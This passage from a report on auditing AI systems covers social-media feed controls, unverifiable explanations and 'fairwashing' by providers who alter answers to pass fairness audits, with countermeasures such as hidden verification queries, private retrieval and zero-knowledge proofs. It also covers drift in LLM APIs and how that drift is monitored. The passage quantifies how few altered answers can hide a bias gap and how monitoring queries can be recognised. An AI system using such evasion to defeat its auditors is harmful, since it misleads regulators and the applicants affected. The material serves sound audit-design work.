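|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse may not mean that the control failed, because the accounts had started watching every video on the topic again, and a user who did so might want more. But someone trying to give up betting may watch one video in a weak moment and not want the rest. The results support a claim that the button reduces unwanted videos, but count against a claim that it keeps them away whatever the user does later.

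The test accounts also behaved more consistently than most people do. They rejected every video they recognised as on the topic, showed no interest in anything else and never liked a post or followed anyone. Real users first have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. A large effect in an experiment may therefore do little for people who complain about unwanted videos, so an audit of whether users control their feeds should also measure how many know the button exists.

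### Explanations from a system nobody can inspect

Companies sometimes explain individual decisions, as Facebook did with its "Why I am seeing this" button on adverts. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) argue that the recipient can't check such an explanation. They compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes.

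Suppose a lender secretly rejects everyone over 60. A 62-year-old with £3,000 in savings applies, and the lender replies that it rejects anyone with less than £5,000 in savings. The applicant can confirm that they have less than £5,000 and that the lender rejected them, but not that the lender would reject a younger person with the same savings.

The general argument divides the facts about an applicant into those the company is willing to mention, m, and those it wants to hide, h. Its real rule, C, uses both. After calculating the decision C(m, h), the company invents a second rule, D, which uses only m and gives the same answer for this applicant:

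D(m) = C(m, h)

It then explains D instead of C. A suitable D always exists because it has to match only one decision. For example, D could reject this applicant and accept everyone else. With two possible decisions, half of all the rules based on m alone would give the required answer. An honest explanation and an invented one can therefore look identical to the recipient, however carefully they read.

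A second case can expose the deception. If a 49-year-old with £3,000 in savings gets a loan, the stated rule is false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair. They have the same m and different h, and receive different decisions:

C(m, h₁) ≠ C(m, h₂)

Such a pair exists if and only if the hidden facts affect at least one of the rule's decisions.

Auditors can look for these pairs by collecting decisions and explanations from many applicants and checking whether anyone received a loan even though the reason given for someone else's rejection also applied to them. They can also run a matched-input test, varying only a suspected hidden fact.

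Le Merrer and Trédan tried the second method on models trained to judge credit risk from German bank data. For 50 customers, they replaced one or more of four attributes (employment, age, sex and personal status, and status as a foreigner) with another customer's. Changing all four at once altered 4.25% of decisions, and changing only sex and personal status altered 0.27%. If a share q of pairs is incoherent, the chance that n random pairs include no incoherent pair is (1 − q)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 110 pairs at the higher rate and 1,700 at the lower one. Le Merrer and Trédan give larger estimates of 160 and 2,555 pairs.

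When a company hides facts about how its AI system makes decisions, the deception is hard to detect for someone applying for one loan. It is much less of an obstacle for an auditor with black-box access, who can send many queries. Name-swapping audits of hiring models, for example, used over 20,000 pairs per model. The larger difficulties are that the auditor has to guess which facts the company is hiding, and that the company can block anyone who sends too many queries.

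The method works only on explanations that state a rule. An auditor can disprove "We reject anyone with less than £5,000" by finding one accepted applicant who had less, but almost no evidence could disprove "your savings were one factor in our decision." The auditor should therefore treat a vague explanation as untested and ask the company which change would have reversed the decision. The auditor can easily check the answer by submitting the changed application.

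### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have some legitimate reasons to withhold information. A competitor could copy X's ranking weights, and spammers who knew its exact moderation thresholds could avoid triggering them. Le Merrer and Trédan note that a lender may leave a factor out of its explanations to protect a business secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. An incoherent pair proves that an explanation was false or incomplete, but the auditor needs to identify the hidden factor before alleging discrimination.

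Secrecy justifies some omissions better than others. X does not share its ranking weights outside the company. But Instagram already sends all 236 data fields to the browser of anyone who views the post, so Meta has little basis for calling them secret when a researcher requests them. Collecting this data in bulk can still affect people's privacy, but that justifies security rules rather than the removal of moderation labels.

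Privacy rules can also destroy evidence. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete any post that is no longer available. This protects people who regret what they posted, but it removes the posts that an auditor of TikTok's moderation most needs to see. Keeping anonymous counts of deleted posts, by topic and number of views, would preserve some of the evidence without keeping the posts.

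Companies can often disclose enough for an auditor to test a specific claim without publishing everything. To support a claim that the checkmark doesn't increase a post's reach, X could give an auditor the scores of matched posts with and without it, and keep the weights confidential. For the political labels, the auditor needs to know which systems receive them, but not which users saw which posts. Without the weights, however, nobody can test Musk's claim that anyone can predict the feed. If X has good reasons to keep the weights secret, it should make a narrower claim.

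## Checking that the auditor sees the real system

An audit result describes the system the auditor tested. It is useful to the public only if ordinary users get the same system, and the provider usually controls what each of them gets. A provider that recognises an audit could give the auditor different answers from those it gives ordinary users. It could also answer honestly, pass the audit, and then change the system. Researchers call the effort to look fair without being fair "fairwashing".

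The risk depends on how the auditor reaches the system. An auditor who submits résumés through a public application portal gets the same service as any applicant, unless something marks the applications as a test. The risk is higher for regulators, because they generally have to announce an audit and may have to use an interface that the provider built for the audit. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor who can query only such an interface can't tell whether the answers are genuine, however many queries they send. If altered answers meet the fairness limit, some fair system could have given the same answers honestly.

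### Meta's advertisement library

In 2024 Japanese regulators were concerned about fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and looked for them in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of adverts on its platforms. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser, according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam adverts in the library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

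Within a few months, Meta's staff found fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator welcomed the decline, and Japan did not introduce the requirement. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam adverts from the library was not misleading, because Meta also removes them from its platforms. He said that fewer scam adverts in the library means fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

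The documents and Stone's reply are compatible. The deleted adverts were gone for everyone, so the library did not show the regulators anything false. But after Meta had removed scam adverts from the results of the searches regulators were most likely to run, those results were no longer a good guide to how many scam adverts remained. Regulators could reduce this problem by picking new search terms at random each time, or by checking the library against adverts that users report.

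### How much a few answers can hide

A provider may need to alter very few answers to change the result of an audit. In the earlier example of a hiring tool with 200 applicants in each group and a gap of 0.10, each answer changes one group's selection rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so two altered answers are enough to hide 0.01 of the gap. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the general rule:

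altered answers needed ≥ (gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group in the audit

Reducing the gap from 10 points to a tolerance of 5 would take 10 altered answers out of 400. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belonged to group B, each answer about them would count for 2.5 points, so two altered answers would hide the same 5 points. This is another reason to include similar numbers of applicants from each group.

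### Changes after the audit

A company that answers honestly can still change its decisions later about people the auditor did not check. Verma and colleagues calculated how far it could always widen the gap in this way:

rise in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s_max

- N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. They are the rejected members of the favoured group and the accepted members of the other group.
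- B is the number of cases the auditor checks.
- s_max is the number of people in the larger group.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the selection rates are 50% for group A and 40% for group B, and the auditor checks 400 cases. The company could accept the 500 rejected members of group A and reject the 400 accepted members of group B, so N is 900. The auditor can block at most 400 of these changes. Each of the other 500 widens the gap by 1/1,000, so the gap can rise by 0.5, from 0.10 to 0.60.

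This is the least the gap could rise, because it assumes that all 400 checks fall on the 900 people whose decisions could be changed to widen the gap. The auditor would have to know the decisions in advance to choose such a sample. The sample would also be useless for measuring the gap, since it would contain only rejected people from group A and accepted people from group B. A random sample of 200 people from each group would block about 180 of the 900 changes, and the gap could rise by about 0.72.

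The calculation also assumes that the company can reverse any decision without affecting the others. When Verma and colleagues tried the same thing with logistic regression and small neural networks, using data on students, borrowers and defendants, the gap rose by much less than the formula allows. Logistic regression applies one set of weights to everybody, so reversing one applicant's result also changes the scores of similar applicants, and these changes soon contradict an answer the auditor has on record. On the COMPAS data, once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases, the gap could rise very little with logistic regression.

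Large models can memorise exceptions, and a provider can override individual answers outside the model. Knowing that a company uses a simple model therefore helps an auditor only if they also know that nothing else affects the decisions.

### Hidden verification queries

An auditor can test whether answers are being altered for the audit by including queries whose ordinary answers they already know. For example, the auditor could submit 50 applications through the public portal, record the results, and later include the same 50 in the official audit. If the tool has no random element, any difference shows that the two sets of answers came from different systems or different versions. The auditor should collect both sets close together in time, so that a routine update is an unlikely explanation.

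Godinot and colleagues give the probability that at least one verification query reveals an alteration:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

Here n is the number of answers in the audit, m is the number the provider alters, k is the number of verification queries, and q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a verification query. Each verification query exposes the alteration with probability q × m / n, and the provider goes undetected only if all k queries fail to expose it. The table shows the results for an audit of 400 answers with 50 verification queries.

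| Altered answers | Share of the audit | Detection if q = 1 | Detection if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 72% | 47% |
| 40 | 10% | over 99% | 92% |

Verification queries are therefore good at exposing a provider that hides a large gap, but not one that needs to alter only two answers. To catch the second provider with 95% probability, the auditor would need to know the correct answers to more than three-quarters of the audit queries already, and would then have little reason to use the special interface.

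The auditor can also get the known answers from experts or paid volunteers instead of the public service. This evidence is weaker because people supply the right answer rather than the one the system normally gives. If the system's answer during the audit differs from theirs, the cause may be an ordinary error rather than deception.

### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues' main proposal makes verification queries more effective by preventing the provider from knowing which answers the auditor will use. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry. In an audit of the hiring tool, it would work like this:

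1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 applications.
2. The provider runs its tool on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table.
3. The provider sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the table. The auditor can't read the answers from the digest, but can use it to check that later replies come from the same table.
4. The auditor secretly draws 400 applications at random, adds the verification queries, and retrieves the answers in encrypted form.
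5. The auditor checks the replies against the digest, calculates the gap, and compares the verification answers with the known ones.

The retrieval in the fourth step uses encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. To read the third of five answers, the auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds the results. The sum is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can decrypt. The actual system arranges the answers in a grid to save time.

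A provider that wants to hide a gap now has to alter answers across the whole candidate set. The auditor's random sample may show a larger gap than the candidate set does, so the provider also needs a safety margin. The paper's main theorem states how many altered answers are enough to pass with probability 1 − δ:

altered answers = (gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group in the candidate set

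margin = √(2 × ln(4/δ) / size of the smaller group in the audit)

The paper presents this number as a measure of how hard manipulation becomes, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient, so a provider might succeed with fewer.

Suppose the candidate set has 1,000 people from each group and a gap of 0.10, the tolerance is 0.09, and the auditor draws 200 people from each group. For a 95% chance of passing, the margin is about 0.21. This exceeds the tolerance, so even removing the whole gap would not satisfy the theorem's condition. The theorem is conservative, however, and an ordinary approximation gives a better estimate of the provider's chances. The last column again assumes 50 verification queries that the provider can't recognise.

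| Audit | Altered answers | Share altered | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider knows the 400 cases | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | Certain | 22% |
| Hidden cases, gap cut to 0.09 | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | About 50% | 22% |
| Hidden cases, gap removed | 100 of 2,000 | 5% | About 96% | 92% |

The provider's uncertainty protects the audit, because the provider can either alter few answers and have an even chance of failing, or alter many and probably be caught. A larger candidate set does not improve detection by itself, since 10 altered answers in 2,000 are as hard to find as 2 in 400.

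Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. Hiding the audit set raised the probability of detection. With 50 verification queries, it rose from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data, and from 20% to 36% for sex in data on credit card customers. In social media posts where the smaller language group made up 8%, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, still too low to be useful.

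The doubling is partly due to the set-up. In the ordinary audit the provider removes half the gap, while the numbers for the hidden audit correspond to removing all of it. A provider that accepted a greater risk of failing the fairness test would alter fewer answers, and the advantage would shrink.

The cryptographic exchange is fast and transfers little data. With a table of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, it took about one millisecond and 8 kibibytes of data. With a table of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 mebibytes. These figures exclude the preparation of the table. The provider also has to run its model on every candidate, which in the example above means five times as many cases as the auditor uses.

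The protocol needs a regulator that can impose it and a candidate set that resembles the people the system judges. The provider still knows all 2,000 candidates and could treat them differently from everyone else. Only the verification queries connect the table to ordinary use, so the auditor should send them through the public service where possible. A stronger version would run the model on encrypted applications, so the provider would never see the candidate set. According to Godinot and colleagues, this still takes a lot of computation and often requires changes to the model.

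### Comparing the other safeguards

Auditors have at least four other ways to check that they are seeing the real system.

| Safeguard | What it can show | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with public use | Audit answers match those that users get | Access to the public service without being recognised | Honest differences can look like manipulation |
| Private prior knowledge | Audit answers are plausible for this task | Labelled cases the provider has not seen | Ordinary errors leave room to hide a gap |
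| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret model meets a stated criterion | The provider's cooperation | Proving each later decision is expensive |
| Secure hardware | An approved program produced the answers | A provider that runs its system on such hardware | The auditor must trust the manufacturer |

Independent researchers acting on their own initiative can use only two of the four checks: comparison with public use and private prior knowledge. A regulator may be able to demand any of the four.

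### Comparison with public use

An auditor with access to both an official interface and the public service can compare the two. If both accept the same input and the system has no random element, a single difference in output proves that they differ. Often the inputs don't correspond exactly. For example, the official interface of a hiring tool may have a field for sex, while the public form has a field only for a name.

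Garcia Bourrée and colleagues allow for such mismatches. In their example, a rule that infers sex from the last letter of a French first name is right 94.2% of the time, so about 7 of 127 comparisons would disagree even if the provider were honest. The auditor should suspect manipulation only if there are more disagreements than chance could plausibly explain.

In one simulation, a provider's income-prediction model had an impact ratio of 0.24 for women, far below the four-fifths threshold. The provider altered 32% of the unfavourable answers about women on the official interface, which was enough to pass. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons detected the changes 70% of the time. With about 340 comparisons, detection was practically certain, but that left fewer queries for measuring fairness.

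The auditor has to estimate the matching error from independent data, such as a census. If the provider supplied that figure, it could choose one high enough to explain away the disagreements. The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor on the public service.

A discrepancy in the data can have an innocent explanation. For example, many of the posts missing from TikTok's research interface may no longer be on the platform. An auditor should rule out such explanations before accusing a provider of deception.

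### Private prior knowledge

Without a second source, the auditor can still check whether the answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied an auditor who privately collects cases with known correct answers. Altering answers to make them look fair often makes them less accurate. The auditor therefore sets a maximum error rate, such as that of the best available model for the task, and suspects manipulation if the error rate of the audit answers is higher.

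The auditor must keep the data private. The paper proves that if a provider knows which answers the auditor would accept as plausible, it can always find a set of them that also looks fair. Public benchmarks are therefore a poor basis for this check. The method also fails if the right answers are perfectly balanced between the groups, because making the answers more equal may then not make them look less plausible.

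A model's ordinary errors also give the provider room to hide unfairness. Suppose the auditor tests 500 people from each group and tolerates an error rate of 20%, while the provider's real model is wrong in 18% of cases. The provider can alter 20 of the 1,000 answers without exceeding the limit, even if every alteration adds an error. That is enough to hide 4 percentage points of the gap between the groups. A lower limit would leave less room for manipulation, but it could also lead the auditor to accuse an honest provider with a mediocre model.

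Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this on census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. Without a limit on errors, the manipulated answers typically hid gaps of 10 to 20 points. With the limit in place, they increased the audit from 100 cases to as many as 5,000. The gap a provider could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four combinations of task and model shown, where the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling. Good models make few errors on that task, so the auditor could set a strict limit. In the other three, some unfairness stayed hidden however large the audit was.

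### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In an audit, the secret is usually the model. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, which hides the model but makes any later substitution detectable. The provider then proves that the committed model meets a fairness criterion.

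Proving the model's answers on a test dataset one by one is slow. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a limit on the gap from the model's weights and statistics about the population. These statistics are the difference between the groups' averages on each feature, such as income, and how far individual values can lie from those averages. They might come from a census, and the proof covers any population that fits them.

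FairZK produced a proof for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. An earlier method took several minutes for a network with 130 parameters. A second earlier method would have needed an estimated 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters.

The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the limit applies to the difference in its average output. If an employer interviews everyone above a pass mark, the selection rates may differ much more than the averages. An auditor testing a claim about selection rates would therefore need a proof about the decisions themselves.

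The 343 seconds also cover only the proof about the model. To show that a particular rejection came from the committed model, the provider must produce a separate proof for that decision. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a provider could prove a random selection of decisions, or those applicants dispute, but could hardly prove every answer from a busy chatbot.

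In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that a model can earn a valid certificate and still perform badly on new cases if the provider knows the audit data in advance. They propose that the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh data. For example, with 10,000 fresh cases, an auditor who aims for an error rate of at most 5% could pass models that err on up to 7% of the sample. A model whose true error rate exceeds 9% would then have less than a 0.1% chance of passing. The auditor can't safely reuse these cases, because the provider has now seen them.

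### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement that identifies the program. An auditor could use the signature to confirm that an answer came from an approved version of the hiring tool. This generally takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. But Godinot and colleagues point out that the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and that needing special equipment limits where the method is practical.

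The hardware would have to sign ordinary applicants' results as well as the auditor's. Otherwise the signatures would show only that the auditor had tested the approved program, and the provider could use a different one for everyone else. Even if every result were signed, the auditor would need to check what happens to the scores afterwards, because an employer's software could still change or ignore a signed score.

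## How long an audit result stays valid

A check that the tested system is the real one holds only for the day of the test, and the audit result can expire later even if the provider is honest. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens to models that a provider serves to others. In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same, but the provider changes how it serves the model, for example by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name. A result can also expire because the people the system judges change, or because the system's own decisions alter the data it learns from.

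A deployed AI system can change by accident. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded answers from its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected the faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that they affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak. Usually, though, the provider makes the change deliberately. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still works, so a hiring tool built on it would keep running on a different model.

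### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. On questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March and only 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered almost all of them, but 27% of its answers changed. Running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness explains only a small part of the change.

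*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper's first version, attributes the prime-number result to a change in which answer GPT-4 usually guessed, rather than to the loss of capability that many readers inferred. That version tested only prime numbers, and the March model almost always guessed "prime" while the June model almost always guessed "composite". Both did badly once the test included composite numbers without small factors. The figures above come from a later version of the paper, which added composite numbers of every kind, including many even numbers that the March model could recognise as composite.

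The critique matters less for a fairness audit, which measures behaviour. If a hiring model switched from mostly answering "yes" to mostly answering "no", applicants' prospects would change even if the model had lost no ability. But Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates, so an auditor could have avoided the problem by always requesting the March version while OpenAI kept it available.

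### The same audit a year later

Facchini tested whether a dated model name is enough. Each prompt told a language model that it was a venture capitalist, described a startup and its founder, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. Each founder profile combined one of 36 names, which signalled sex and one of six origins, with either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. For each pitch, each model judged all 216 profiles 25 times, making 5,400 calls.

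| Round | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired two of the four models tested in the first. Together AI, the service Facchini had used to access a DeepSeek model, had withdrawn that model. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, and Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts as before.

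The table shows the main effects for GPT-4.1 as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the amounts vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. A plus sign means more money for the group named first.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and other universities | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
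| Women and men | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| French and white American names | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese and US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British and US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite premium persisted but fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and the advantage for French names disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects in the study, which allowed for dependence between calls using the same name, found a difference between the two years that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005). With the same allowance and a correction for multiple testing, no single effect changed significantly. The drop in the elite premium was significant only when Facchini treated all the calls as independent. The evidence that the overall pattern changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the elite premium shrank.

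It is also unclear how much a model's results normally vary, because Facchini repeated each test only once. GPT-4.1's elite premium barely changed in the five weeks between the last two rounds, which suggests that its change over the year was more than noise. But over the same five weeks, the premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes were larger than GPT-4.1's over the whole year.

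The cause of GPT-4.1's change is unknown too. The prompts were identical, but Facchini did not record which model the service reported using in 2025. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or replaced the model itself.

### Successors and notice

Facchini also compared each original model with the replacement its provider offered. For OpenAI, the "original" figures come from September 2026, when Facchini tested both models on the same day.

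| Provider | Elite gap: original | Elite gap: successor | d: original | d: successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Every successor model favoured elite founders, but whether the bias grew depends on which of the two measures is used. Mistral's gap in euros shrank slightly, but its d more than doubled because the new model's investments varied much less. An auditor has to use the same measure each time, or a change of measure may look like a change in the model.

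The bias also took a different form in the DeepSeek successor. The original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, while the gap for the successor was 33 points. Among funded founders, the elite advantage in the amount received fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

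In all four pairs, the nine effects taken together differed significantly between the original and the successor. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's difference remained significant after the strictest correction. A year had also passed between the two tests for every pair except OpenAI's, so other changes may have contributed to the differences.

A deployer could re-audit before each model replacement if it had enough notice. Facchini found that OpenAI and Mistral promise at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and Anthropic promises 60 days, while Google states no minimum for stable versions. Mistral gave only three months' notice for the model in the study. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, it also gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to the shutdown on 14 January 2027, but gave the full six months for GPT-5. OpenAI's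 policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but its list includes no reason for the shorter notice for GPT-4.1. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model, and providers can edit the documents containing these promises at any time.

A notice period only has to be long enough for a new audit, though Facchini stresses that none covers a whole year. One of the 5,400-call tests of Claude took about an hour, so three months should be enough for the technical work, even if hiring an independent auditor takes much longer. Changes without notice are harder to deal with. Anthropic promises that a fixed model name will keep referring to the same model, but the promise excludes its infrastructure, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output.

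### A shared bias and evidence about one model

Facchini explains these results with a theory of "evidence anchoring". How long an audit result lasts depends on whether the bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation accountable for the decisions controls changes to the model. If the models share a bias and a provider controls the changes, the bias persists but the evidence about each model expires. Facchini proposes auditing the whole class or requiring providers to announce changes, keep fixed versions unchanged and identify the model in every answer.

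The study appears to offer strong support for a shared bias. The elite premium was positive in all 16 tests of the original pitch across the three rounds. In October 2026, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 model-pitch combinations, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, Facchini chose the elite premium partly because the test needed a large effect that every model showed. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence of how often other biases persist. Models also plausibly share this bias because past investors tended to reward elite degrees and the models learned from similar text. Providers have more reason to train their models to ignore race than to ignore elite degrees.

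Evidence on other attributes is mixed. The models favoured female founders in all 16 tests, and most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit also favoured women. But that audit's results for race varied between models. GPT-4.1's preference for French names disappeared, which is another sign that effects of origin may not last.

Facchini also wrote the theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds, and specified only the expected direction of the elite premium before the third. Even where the direction held, the size of the premium depended on the startup. Within each of the other five models, the premium on one pitch was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large as on another. Employers or investors could therefore learn about a likely bias from an audit of the whole class, but the audit could not show that a particular tool's gap is below 5 percentage points.

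The claim that evidence about one model expires depends little on the task, because a retired model is unavailable whether the deployer used it to assess startups or job applicants.

### Changing populations and feedback

An audit result can become invalid even if the model doesn't change. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then applied the unchanged models to almost 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. The accuracy gap between men and women widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy also fell faster for black patients than for white ones. The patient population changed over the same period, and women's share of the operations, for example, rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023.

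The conclusion depended on the measure here too. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men but not for women, which narrowed the calibration gap, while the accuracy gap widened.

Davis and colleagues also adjusted the models whenever their overall calibration deteriorated. This brought the accuracy gap between men and women in the readmission model close to its original size, but had no effect on the same gap in the pneumonia model. In the pneumonia model, the adjustments also improved calibration more for men than for women, which brought back a calibration gap that had been closing. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons, but it gives auditors a reason to test again after any update, including one intended as an improvement.

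Feedback can have a similar effect. Suppose a hiring tool selects graduates of a college only while at least half of the people hired from it have done well. The employer hires ten graduates of a women's college, each of whom has a 60% chance of doing well. There is about a 17% chance that four or fewer will do well, in which case the tool stops selecting the college's graduates and gets no new data that could correct the mistake. A fairness audit in the first year might find nothing wrong. Facchini cites a 2024 study of recommender systems by Zhou and colleagues in which a one-time test likewise missed bias that built up through feedback.

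### Keeping the result current

Organisations can respond to these changes in at least four ways.

| Approach | Who must act | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | The deployer and an independent auditor | One full audit a year | Changes between audits |
| Re-audit after a change | The provider announces the change and the deployer orders the audit | A full audit for every trigger | Unannounced changes |
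| Recorded model versions | The provider names the model in every answer and the deployer stores the name | A little storage | Changes under the same name |
| Continuous monitoring | The deployer, or any outsider who can query the model | From cents to thousands of dollars a year per model | Often, whether the change affects fairness |

Yearly audits, which New York City requires for hiring tools, are easy to schedule and enforce. But within nine months, deployers could no longer reach three of Facchini's four original models by the same route. A one-year certificate for any of them would have stayed valid for more than three months after that. Running 5,400 prompts as short as Facchini's would cost less than $10 at GPT-4.1's prices, so most of the expense of an audit is likely to be the auditor's time.

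Facchini would require a new audit when the provider announces a retirement or redirect, or when the technical identifier attached to the model's answers changes. A deployer should also repeat the audit when it makes changes of its own, such as a new prompt or pass mark, or when the mix of applicants changes greatly. It also needs to decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists as unresolved whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool.

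Version records are easy to keep and make other evidence easier to interpret. Nobody can explain GPT-4.1's change, partly because there were no version records in 2025. These records are not enough, though, because Claude's elite premium rose while the reported model name stayed the same. The deployer should also keep the exact prompts and scoring rules to rule out a change in the test itself.

Continuous monitoring has become much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve their models. They recorded each model's probabilities for the first word or word fragment of its answer and looked for lasting shifts. This costs about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected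 changes, none of which providers confirmed. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but the monitoring ended in December 2025, so it covered only the first three months of Facchini's year. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities this method needs.

The method in Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 paper needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which two possible first words are almost tied, because a tiny change in the model can then reverse its choice. The probability that the model picks the first of the two words is:

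probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference / temperature))

Here "difference" is the gap between the raw scores the model gives the two words, and the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.01, tied words each have a 50% chance. If a small change to the model raises the first word's score by 0.02, its chance rises to 88%. If the first word had started a full point ahead, the model would have chosen it almost every time before and after the change, and the monitor would not have detected the change.

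The researchers found such prompts by submitting random inputs three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They tested the method on 131 endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the answers.

Both methods detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether any group is worse off, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to repeat the fairness audit. A provider could also recognise the monitoring queries and keep its answers to them constant, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the earlier result still holds.

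Neither method can detect a change in the applicants, because such a change leaves the model the same. The deployer also needs to track the selection rates of real applicants by group, using a method that stays valid under repeated checking, such as the betting test. This takes more work than querying a model, because the deployer has to record applicants' sex and race, and a small employer may need years to collect enough data.

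## What inside access adds

An auditor can't learn the selection rates of real applicants by querying a hiring tool, because those rates are in the employer's records. To answer other questions, an auditor needs the model's weights, its training data or a conversation with the people who built it. Researchers disagree about how often an audit needs any of these.

### The argument that queries are not enough

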